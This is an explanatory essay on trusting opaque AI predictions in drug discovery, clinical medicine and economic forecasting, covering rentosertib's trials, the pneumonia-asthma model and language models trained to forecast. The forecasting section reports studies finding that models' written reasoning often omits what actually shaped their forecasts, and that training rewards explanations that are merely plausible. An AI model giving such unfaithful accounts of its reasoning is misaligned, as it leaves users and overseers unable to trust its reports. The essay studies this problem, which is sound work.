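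Another reply is that scientists have always relied on colleagues and instruments they do not fully understand. AI may not create a new kind of dependence, but it could spread errors more widely, because thousands of laboratories using the same model may all receive the same mistaken suggestion, while colleagues tend to make different mistakes.

A written mechanism can also improve understanding by giving scientists something specific to test, as the predicted target did for enterololin. How much it helps depends largely on what people do with it. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis*, argues that a scientist's role can now shrink largely to setting a goal, prompting the system and supervising it. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI*, an opinion article from 2026, warns that keeping people involved is not enough if they cannot engage meaningfully with an opaque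 system. An experiment could test whether the explanations help by giving two groups of experts the same list of drugs, showing only one group the written mechanisms, and comparing how many of each group's choices work in the laboratory.

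## How a drug is tested when nobody can explain it

A drug that works in cultured cells is years away from patients. Before a regulator approves it, the developer has to show in people that it works and is acceptably safe, but does not have to show why. Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, has reached trials in patients, unlike halicin and enterololin. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the protein the drug acts on and the molecule itself.

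The disease is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually replaces working lung. "Idiopathic" means doctors do not know the cause. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not stop it, and most patients die within a few years of diagnosis.

### How AI chose the target and the molecule

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the two programs that Insilico used. The first, PandaOmics, looks for proteins that a drug might usefully target. It combines several methods for ranking genes from most to least promising. Some use biological measurements from patients' tissue, while others use maps of how proteins interact, or the text of papers, grant applications and trial records.

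Insilico checked these methods by training them on data from before a certain date and measuring how well they predicted which targets drug companies would pursue afterwards. A method scores well on this test if it anticipates the industry's interest. Companies often have good biological reasons for choosing a target, but they also follow fashions, and many of the targets they pursue never lead to a successful drug. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that blocking a protein would help patients.

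For IPF, the researchers limited the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them. They also filtered the results for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could block the protein. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

Zuojun Xu, who leads the trials of rentosertib, said in an announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026) that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis". Ren and colleagues make the more modest claim that nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF. Earlier research had already connected it with several signalling pathways that drive fibrosis, including that of TGF-β, a protein that helps turn ordinary cells into producers of scar tissue. PandaOmics may therefore have found TNIK by combining facts that scientists had already published separately. The researchers' breakdown of its scores supports this,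 since it connects TNIK with genes and processes already associated with the disease.

The second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit TNIK, but people set the main requirements. They chose the pocket where the kinase normally holds ATP, the molecule that supplies its phosphate. They required the designs to form a hydrogen bond at one point in this pocket and favoured those that also filled a cavity behind it. The first promising compounds bound tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly and broke down too quickly in liver preparations. Further rounds of design led to rentosertib.

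Rentosertib therefore had a proposed mechanism of action before any patient took it, and some of the evidence for that mechanism is independent of the AI. Reducing TNIK genetically in cultured lung cells caused many of the same changes as the drug. *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* also reports that a different TNIK inhibitor reduced lung scarring caused by radiation in mice.

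However, rentosertib also acts on kinases other than TNIK. It halves TNIK's activity at 31 nanomolar, and halves the activity of several other kinases at higher concentrations that are still below 1,000 nanomolar. Most of these also regulate processes that drive fibrosis, and one is a receptor for TGF-β. This may be good for patients, but an improvement in their lungs would not prove that inhibiting TNIK caused it.

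### The trial in 71 patients

After tests in healthy volunteers, Xu's team ran a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients that mainly examines safety, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The trial involved 22 centres, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led it. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the following figures for side effects.

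| Group | Patients | Had any adverse event | Had a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 patients |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 patients |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 patients |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 patients |

The trial measured lung function by forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. In the group taking 60 mg once a day, average FVC rose by 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml). In the placebo group, it fell by 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6 ml).

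The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the groups as independent, gives a 95% interval for this difference of about −11 to 249 ml. The result is encouraging but compatible with no benefit. Testing three doses also made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance.

The safety results are uncertain for the same reason. Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. If the drug made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Serious adverse events include hospital stays and other problems that the drug may not have caused. But PUMCH's statement that the trial found "no serious safety issues" is more reassuring than these numbers justify. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common side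 effects that led patients to stop treatment.

Blood tests showed that levels of several proteins associated with scarring fell in the 60 mg group, which PUMCH describes as further confirmation of how rentosertib works. The changes support the idea that the drug reduces scarring, but they do not show that it does so through TNIK, because any drug that reduced scarring might produce the same changes.

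In September 2026, Insilico announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, the large kind of trial that usually precedes an application for approval. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks, and its main measure is how quickly their FVC declines. No regulator has approved rentosertib yet, and Xu expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists a separate phase 2a trial planned for 60 patients in the United States. In April 2026, Chinese regulators cleared an inhaled version for a first trial, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026).

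The use of AI to discover a drug is not yet a reason to expect the drug to succeed in trials. According to AJMC, Insilico's chief executive and his colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that drugs discovered with AI had failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs, and that none had made it through phase 3.

### Approval without a known mechanism

Since 1962, US law has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, in addition to evidence that it is safe. The law does not require them to explain how the drug works. The FDA expects companies to describe the mechanism on the drug's label or state there that it is unknown.

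The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and its label still describes its mechanism as unknown. Scientists also disagree about exactly how paracetamol relieves pain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors had decades of good evidence that it worked before anyone could explain how. In 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation.

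A developer that does not know how a drug works can still test it in a trial, but has less idea which doses to try and which organs to monitor.

### Should doctors trust results or explanations?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defended medicine's reliance on results against people who wanted medical AI to be explainable even if this made it less accurate. He argued that medicine's understanding of causes is often incomplete or mistaken, and that doctors have repeatedly adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing. When causes are this poorly understood, he argued, people should give more weight to careful tests of how accurately and reliably a system performs a particular task. He noted that doctors had used aspirin and lithium successfully without knowing how they worked.

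Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a large trial in the late 1980s, however, patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. Doctors were right about how the drugs affected the heartbeat but wrong to conclude that this would prevent deaths.

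*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "interpretable" models, which are simple enough for people to follow, from "explainable" ones, which remain opaque but come with an explanation produced afterwards. Developers usually produce the explanation by fitting a second, simpler model to the first model's outputs. Suppose a neural network estimates the risk of cancer from a scan, and the simpler model attributes a high estimate to the irregular edge of a growth. The simpler model was built to match the network's estimates, so the network may not have used the edge at all.

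Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because doctors may believe they understand the network better when they do not. They add that a tiny change to a scan can produce a very different explanation, and that a convincing explanation can make doctors overconfident. If regulators accepted only models that simpler ones can imitate well, they might exclude some of the most accurate models. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators demand clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. But for decisions that raise questions of fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were less accurate.

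Their objection applies less to drug discovery, because they accept that researchers may use such explanations to generate hypotheses to test. Wong and colleagues used the substructures behind their network's antibiotic scores in this way.

Both arguments hold only if someone runs the tests. Babic and colleagues note that most AI medical devices had reached the US market through a procedure that requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device, and usually no clinical trial. Doctors using such a device may have neither an explanation nor a trial result to rely on. New drugs normally go through trials, but governments seldom have comparable trials for policies.

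*When AI predicts what works, but not why* (People's Daily Online, November 2026) reports that two scientists at a forum in Shanghai gave these points different weight. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was not worried by opaque models because "biology is working with black boxes all the time". He thought it more important to test predictions against reliable data and have other scientists reproduce the findings. Daniela Rhodes, a structural biologist from Cambridge, agreed that treatments have often worked before anyone understood them, and said that any drug needs rigorous trials whether a chemist or an AI designed it. But she stressed that even a very good prediction of a protein's structure is still a prediction.

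Levitt and Rhodes disagreed more clearly about simulating patients. Levitt expects that within ten years researchers could try a drug on computer models of 1,000 patients before giving it to real ones, but he doesn't think this could replace clinical trials. Rhodes called the idea science fiction for now. She said many drug trials have enrolled mainly men within a limited range of ages, so researchers still know too little about how other people respond. Levitt also said that a lack of clinical data was the biggest obstacle, and that models might not be able to predict how patients with rare conditions would respond. Virtual patients would therefore be least reliable for some of the people ordinary trials leave out.

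### How rare a harm can a trial rule out?

Even a well-run trial may miss a harm because it includes too few patients. Suppose a drug causes a particular injury with probability p in each patient. The chance that none of n patients has the injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

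Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular injury, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the injury's rate at about 1 in 1,000. The trial therefore cannot exclude a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, about 1,000 of them could suffer the injury.

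In the phase 2a trial of rentosertib, 54 patients took the drug. A harm that none of them had could still affect up to about 1 patient in 18. Even if all 320 patients in the phase 3 trial took rentosertib and none had a particular injury, that injury could still affect up to about 1 patient in 107. The actual upper limit will be higher because some of the 320 will take a placebo.

The rule applies to injuries that would be noticed as soon as one occurred. A drug that slightly increases the rate of a common problem is much harder to detect. Suppose 1 in 100 patients would have a heart attack during the trial without the drug, and the drug causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients. Researchers would need roughly 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase by the usual statistical standard. Very few drug trials are nearly that large.

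Adding patients to a trial does not reveal harms that appear after it ends, such as the heart damage in the invented case. Partly for this reason, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, but those reports come only after patients have been harmed.

### What an explanation added in the case of terfenadine

Knowing how a drug behaves in the body can sometimes reveal such harms before enough cases accumulate to show them. Terfenadine, which the FDA approved in 1985, was a popular hay fever treatment because it did not make people sleepy. In 1990, doctors described a woman who had developed a dangerous heart rhythm while taking it with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug.

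Researchers worked out the cause over the next few years. Normally, an enzyme called CYP3A4 converts almost all the terfenadine a person swallows into fexofenadine before the drug reaches the rest of the body. Ketoconazole blocks the enzyme, so unconverted terfenadine builds up in the blood. At high levels, terfenadine blocks a channel that heart cells use to reset their electrical charge after each beat, which can make the heart beat chaotically.

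A trial would have had little chance of detecting the interaction with ketoconazole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 200 patients also took ketoconazole, and that 1 in 50 of those who combined the drugs had the rhythm disturbance. The overall rate would be 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a trial would need 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Trials also often exclude people who take certain other medicines, which would make a case even less likely.

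Once researchers knew the mechanism, they could expect trouble from severe liver disease and from anything else that strongly blocks CYP3A4, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, without waiting for cases of each. The explanation also pointed to a safer drug, fexofenadine, which relieves hay fever without the same effect on the heart. The FDA approved it in 1996, and terfenadine left the US market soon afterwards. Drug companies now routinely check whether new molecules block the heart channel or interfere with enzymes such as CYP3A4.

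Insilico's chemists used this kind of knowledge. The early TNIK inhibitors blocked enzymes from the same family as CYP3A4, which could have raised the levels of other medicines in patients' blood. The chemists tried to correct this and the other problems before they settled on rentosertib.

Scientists already knew that terfenadine relieved hay fever by blocking histamine receptors, but this had nothing to do with its danger to the heart. Knowing why a drug works may therefore reveal little about its harms, which can depend on how the body breaks down the drug and what else the drug binds to. Confirming that rentosertib works through TNIK would likewise not explain why some patients had liver problems.

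Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that a model that predicts toxicity accurately still cannot help researchers explain an unexpected failure if it does not identify the biochemical cause. A model trained only on patients who took one medicine at a time might well have rated terfenadine safe. After the first case with ketoconazole, its users would have known the prediction was wrong but would have had no reason to suspect erythromycin.

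### What the FDA asks about AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, draft guidance issued in January 2025, covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to FDA figures published with the draft, the agency had experience with more than 500 submissions containing AI components since 2016.

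The draft sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for its task. Suppose a company wants to use a model to identify trial participants who are unlikely to have liver damage, so that they can have fewer blood tests. The steps would apply roughly as follows:

1. **Define the question.** Which participants can safely have fewer tests?
2. **Define the context of use.** The company describes what the model will do and what other evidence doctors will have.
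3. **Assess the risk.** This depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. Here the risk would be high if nobody else checked for liver damage.
4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The plan describes the model, its data and training, and how the company will evaluate it.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results,** including any departures from the plan.
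7. **Decide whether the model is adequate.** If it is not, the company might collect more evidence or give the model a smaller role.

The draft acknowledges that AI models are hard to understand because they are complex, but it defines credibility as trust in a model's *performance* in a particular context of use. A company could in principle meet that standard with a network that nobody can interpret, if the evidence of its accuracy were strong enough for the risk. This is close to London's position.

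The guidance explicitly excludes drug discovery, so it does not cover PandaOmics's choice of TNIK or the network that selected halicin. It would cover a model whose toxicity predictions a company submitted to run fewer animal studies. This matches Duede's distinction between suggesting an idea and justifying it. The disadvantage of excluding discovery is that a discovery model might have picked up a sign of some late harm, and the guidance gives companies no reason to look for it.

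The document is also not binding. The FDA labels it "not for implementation". It was still a draft in July 2026, and the agency appears not to have issued a final version since. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. By November, the FDA (2026) had started calling AI "super intelligence", as an executive order requires, but the new name does not change what companies have to show.

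In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, a set of ten principles for companies to consider when they use AI to develop drugs. The principles are much more general than the draft guidance. Several cover the same topics, including a clear context of use, well-documented data and performance checks that reflect the risk. Others call for human-centred design, expertise from several fields and continued attention to a model after it is introduced. None of the ten headings mentions explaining a model's outputs, and the closest is "clear, essential information".

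## Accurate predictions that mislead when acted on

A clinical trial changes what happens to patients and measures the result. Most predictive models learn from records of what happened while doctors, companies and governments followed their usual practices. Such a model can be very accurate while those practices continue and still be wrong about what would happen if they changed. A well-known case comes from research on pneumonia in the 1990s.

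### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Hospital care is expensive, and many people with mild pneumonia can recover safely at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models that might help doctors identify these people. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models could use up to 46 facts about each patient, such as age, other diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings.

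In the test, each model selected the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of them had died. When the models selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. The eight models' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other, although the neural network had about 600 adjustable numbers and the simplest model had ten.

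*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares the models by AUC, a measure that separates them more clearly. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On these records, neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted facts about a patient. The gap was much larger on another set of pneumonia records, where neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

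The researchers still decided against using the neural networks on patients. One of the other methods had produced written rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of death. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

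The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. But nobody could read the networks to find out what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

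Their caution now looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the same 14,199 patients and found that it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. They suspected the same cause, that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana added heart disease to the list and said he believed the old neural network had learned these patterns too. Nobody had noticed at the time because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

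### A correct prediction and a harmful decision

Suppose asthmatic patients with pneumonia have a 5% risk of death with intensive care and a 15% risk without it (the numbers are invented). Hospitals send all these patients to intensive care, so a model trained on their records predicts a 5% risk, and tests on new patients confirm the prediction.

A hospital then starts sending home every patient whose predicted risk is below 8%. Asthmatic patients qualify, so they no longer receive intensive care, and 150 of every 1,000 die. The model's prediction was correct under the old practice, but acting on it caused 100 extra deaths for every 1,000 of them.

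Statisticians can write the two risks as

P(death | asthma) = 5%

P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) = 15%.

The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a condition that somebody imposes rather than one that appears in the records. More records would make the estimate of the 5% more precise, but they would never reveal the 15%, because no asthmatic patient in the records went without intensive care.

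Cooper and colleagues had recognised the general problem, acknowledging that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have tested this, but sending severely ill people home would have been unethical. They suggested a trial that would randomly give some doctors access to a model's predictions and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. This would measure the effect of using the model, whether or not anyone understood it, although some patients might be harmed before the trial revealed a problem.

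Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) called the uncorrected pneumonia model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before it could guide treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care, and 5% is the right answer for that purpose.

Caruana and colleagues made the repair possible by using a model whose parts people can inspect and edit separately. It calculates a risk score as

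score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient changes the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 therefore means a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds roughly one point, which raises that risk to about 23%. A doctor can look at each curve, and can set the one for asthma to zero or redraw it.

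The repaired model would probably do slightly worse on the test records, because asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. A developer who judged models only by their test results would reject the repair. Doctors would also have to estimate the correct curve for asthma from other knowledge, because it can't be derived from the records. And repairing the asthma curve may not be enough, because wheezing and other signs of asthma have their own curves.

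The explanation in this case correctly described how the model used asthma, but it was dangerously wrong if read as a statement about the disease. It helped only because the researchers already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A chemist who saw an equally misleading pattern in an unfamiliar family of molecules might not know enough to recognize the problem.

### Should people use only models they can read?

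Problems of this kind lead the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to argue, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), that developers should build models people can read from the start instead of adding explanations to models nobody can read. She objects mainly that the added explanations cannot be completely accurate. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and its readers do not know which ones.

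She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program with a trade-secret formula that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues found that a rule using only age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate. That rule fits in a few lines, so people could read it and argue about whether it was fair.

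In 2019, she proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions. One reason is that the proof is so difficult. A hospital can show that the ten readable models it tried all did worse, but it can hardly prove that nobody could build a better one.

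The medical results support her claim about accuracy, at least for data of this kind. Caruana and colleagues tested their readable models on the pneumonia records and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. For the larger task, they trained the models on nearly 200,000 patients, with 3,956 facts about each.

| Model | Can people read it? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
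|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Separate curve for each fact | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves plus selected pairs of facts | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one at a time) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly tied for the most accurate on the larger task. It also roughly matched the neural network of the 1990s, judging by that network's lead of 0.02 over logistic regression. The choice of readable model still mattered, since the researchers who chose logistic regression over the network in the 1990s gave up some accuracy.

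All of these models received facts that people had already named and measured, such as age and blood pressure. The network that found halicin received atoms and bonds, and had to learn which combinations mattered. Nobody has shown that a readable model can match neural networks on molecules, images or ordinary text, so Rudin's rule would have much less effect there. Even a readable model becomes hard to check when it has thousands of curves. For the larger task, Caruana and colleagues could not go through the whole model, so they examined its predictions for three patients.

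People also can't tell what causes what just by reading a model. Caruana and colleagues warn that their models are based on correlation, and that adding or removing one variable could change the curves for the others. For instance, their pneumonia model has a small jump in risk at age 67. The jump might reflect people losing or changing their health insurance when they retire, or it might be an accident of the data.

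### Scoring an economic forecast

Economists face the same difficulty when they forecast inflation, unemployment or election results. Anyone can check these forecasts against what happened, so it is easy to reward accuracy and tempting to take policy advice from accurate forecasters.

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score,

(p − outcome)²,

where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a recession a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

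The score rewards people for stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability q and reports p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30.

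A forecast's Brier score is calculated only from the predicted probability and the outcome, so it doesn't measure whether the forecaster's explanation is true. Suppose three forecasters each put the chance of a recession at 70%. One relied on falling orders for new machinery and says so. Another relied on the same orders but claims to have studied interest rates. The third gives no explanation. If the recession comes, all three score 0.09.

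### Training language models to forecast

Developers can use this score to train a language model on questions whose answers are already known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, they chose a random date before betting closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote some reasoning and a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. Training then made outputs with higher-than-expected rewards more likely.

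This training adjusts both the reasoning and the probability, because the model outputs them together. Reasoning that leads to better probabilities becomes more common, whether or not it describes what influenced the model.

The details of the reward had large effects. A popular training method divides the rewards for each question by how much they vary, which makes rare, severe errors count for less. One model trained this way gave a probability below 10% or above 90% on 39% of questions, and often answered exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers removed the division, the share of such forecasts fell to 8%, but some outputs switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five scores that all reward honest probabilities in theory. Training with the Brier score produced the best Brier results, but training with a logarithmic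 score produced the probabilities that best matched how often events happened.

To keep training stable, Turtel and colleagues penalized outputs that did not explain the answer and allowed a bonus for good explanations. As with other graded explanations, one that was merely plausible could earn the bonus. *AlphaBet* (2026), a later training method, uses only the forecasting score and a penalty for badly formatted answers.

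Models can also appear to forecast well because they have already seen the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's initial training text, and recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training. Turtel and colleagues set the forecast dates for their 1,265 test questions after the last training question had been resolved, and removed questions where a headline revealed later events.

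| Forecaster on the 1,265 questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

A fairly small model therefore beat a leading one in 2025, but people betting money were still much more accurate than either.

### How good are AI forecasters now?

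The gap has since narrowed or closed, depending on the comparison. The forecasting website Metaculus has run tournaments that compare a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.3 (95% confidence interval −4.9 to 2.4) in spring 2026. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the spring tournament.

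In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. Dominus (2026) notes that entrants receive the current market price with some of the questions. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten that price.

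An AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The competition had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of oil and whether governments would restrict new data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimated that the work took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months.

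AI forecasting systems can give reasons for every forecast, which Hindustan Times calls useful for persuading decision-makers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes it gave a 7% chance, citing among other things the large number of cold viruses and the cost of cleaning indoor air. Nobody can score that forecast for many years, so a reader deciding whether to fund research on reducing these infections must judge it mainly by the system's record on shorter questions and the reasons it gives.

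There is direct evidence that such reasons can be incomplete. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model trained to forecast from news articles. The researchers removed an article from the question and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed. When the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning failed to reflect it 23% of the time. When they added false evidence instead, the reasoning failed to reflect its influence only 2.9% of the time. They also made a model answer before it had written any reasoning, and its forecast was already largely fixed.

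Even among people, a good argument is a weak sign of a good forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined more than 55,000 of people's forecasts and the written reasons submitted with them. Language models rated the reasons on 60 patterns of thinking. The combined rating had a correlation of only 0.19 with accuracy, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

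### From forecasts to policy advice

AI forecasts are already reaching policymakers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British company Mantic has worked for the British government. But officials usually want to know what a policy would change, which is different from knowing what will happen.

Conditional forecasts can mislead in the same way. Somebody could ask for the chance of a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election, and again if they lose. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already weak, and the weakness might then continue. The conditional forecast would be correct even if the election result had no effect on the economy, just as the pneumonia model was correct about asthmatic patients without showing that asthma protects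 anyone.

Training on resolved questions does not remove this flaw. A question about what follows a Democratic victory can be settled only if the Democrats win, and then nobody observes what would have followed a defeat. AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, but newer systems had not yet been tested.

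Including more conditions might help. A forecaster could compare worlds that have the same economy before the election, the same wars and the same oil price, and differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI system. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, but that no studies show how well it works. The comparison can still mislead if the list omits an important condition, and the forecaster needs some basis for judging combinations that have never occurred. In the invented hospital, adding "received intensive care" to the records would not have helped, because every asthmatic patient received it.

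The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe both outcomes. Success would be encouraging, but the game's rules stay the same however the players behave.

### When people respond to the policy

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas described a further problem, now known as the Lucas critique. People decide how much to work, how much to save and what prices to charge based partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, they change their behaviour, and the patterns in past data may no longer hold.

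His argument applied to the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that workers expect 2% inflation and agree their wages accordingly. In years when inflation turns out higher, companies receive higher prices while wages stay fixed, so they hire more people. With invented numbers,

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose unemployment has fallen to 5% whenever inflation has reached 4%. A forecasting model could learn this pattern from the records and predict unemployment accurately for decades without accounting for expected inflation, as long as expected inflation stayed the same.

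The government then decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently to keep unemployment at 5%. This works at first. But workers soon expect 4% inflation and demand higher wages, so companies lose their reason to hire more people. Unemployment returns to 6%, and the country now has higher inflation.

The pneumonia problem arose because the records did not show what would happen without intensive care. An experiment would have shown this, if an ethical one had been possible, but an experiment may not solve Lucas's problem. If a government surprised people with 4% inflation for one year, it would correctly measure a fall in unemployment but would be wrong to expect the same from a permanent policy. Economists who accept Lucas's critique try to model the goals and expectations behind people's behaviour. Some AI systems that design policies do something similar by simulating people who adapt.

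Some forecasts remain useful for policy despite the critique. Small or temporary policy changes may have little effect on expectations, and some patterns survive even large changes. But it is impossible to tell which patterns will survive from a model's past accuracy alone, because that accuracy was measured under the old policy.

### Explaining an inflation forecast with Shapley values

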